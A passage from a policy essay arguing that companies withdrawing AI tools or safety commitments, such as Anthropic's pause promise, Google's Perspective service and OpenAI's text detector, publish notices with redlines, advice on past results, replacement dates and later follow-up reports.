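- **The replacement.** The company should name a date and a way for outsiders to check the new tool, or say plainly that there won't be one.
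- **Advice on past results.** People who relied on the tool need to know which of its old answers they should no longer trust.

Anthropic already does part of the first item well. It publishes a list of its policy's versions with their dates, and for most of them it offers a "redline", a copy that marks every change. It offers no redline for version 3.0, which removed the promise to pause. Readers most needed a comparison for that version, though a redline of such a thorough rewrite might have been hard to read.

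Quoting the old promise would also prevent arguments about what the company had promised. In a discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one commenter insisted that Anthropic's employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies, and that the policy read as unconditional. If a company thinks people misunderstood its promise, it should say so in the notice and point to the sentence they misread.

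Perspective shows why advice on past results matters. Hartmann and colleagues point out that the service scored only the first 501 characters of a comment and that its published documentation didn't mention this limit. A researcher who used it to study long comments may have measured only their openings. Google could have told every user this in one sentence of its closure notice. Hartmann and colleagues also describe a widely used open-source testing program in which each test has a version number, and contributors record the date and nature of any change that would make results incomparable. With a record like that, the company would already have had much of the notice written when it withdrew the tool.

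A good notice withdrawing OpenAI's detector would have fitted on one page. OpenAI could have repeated its January test on GPT-4's writing and published the new error rates beside the old ones, so that readers would know whether the detector had got worse or OpenAI had stopped tolerating its faults. It could also have said that schools were using the tool to accuse students, asked the schools to review those cases, and set a date for its next report on text provenance.

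Companies can fairly object that staff numbers can reveal plans to competitors, that admitting a tool harmed people could lead to lawsuits, and that a long list of requirements might discourage them from releasing experimental tools. A small free tool could have a shorter notice than a safety framework, and an independent auditor could confirm the sensitive figures without publishing them. Test results and a date for the replacement would rarely reveal secrets.

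A company could still fill in every heading with vague sentences, so somebody has to check later. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a public commitment, companies report what they have done. The same interval would suit a withdrawal because the company would have time to make progress on a replacement and people would still remember what it promised. California's lawmakers could also specify what developers must put in the justification that SB 53 requires when they change a safety framework, and extend the requirement to detectors and other tools that the public relies on.
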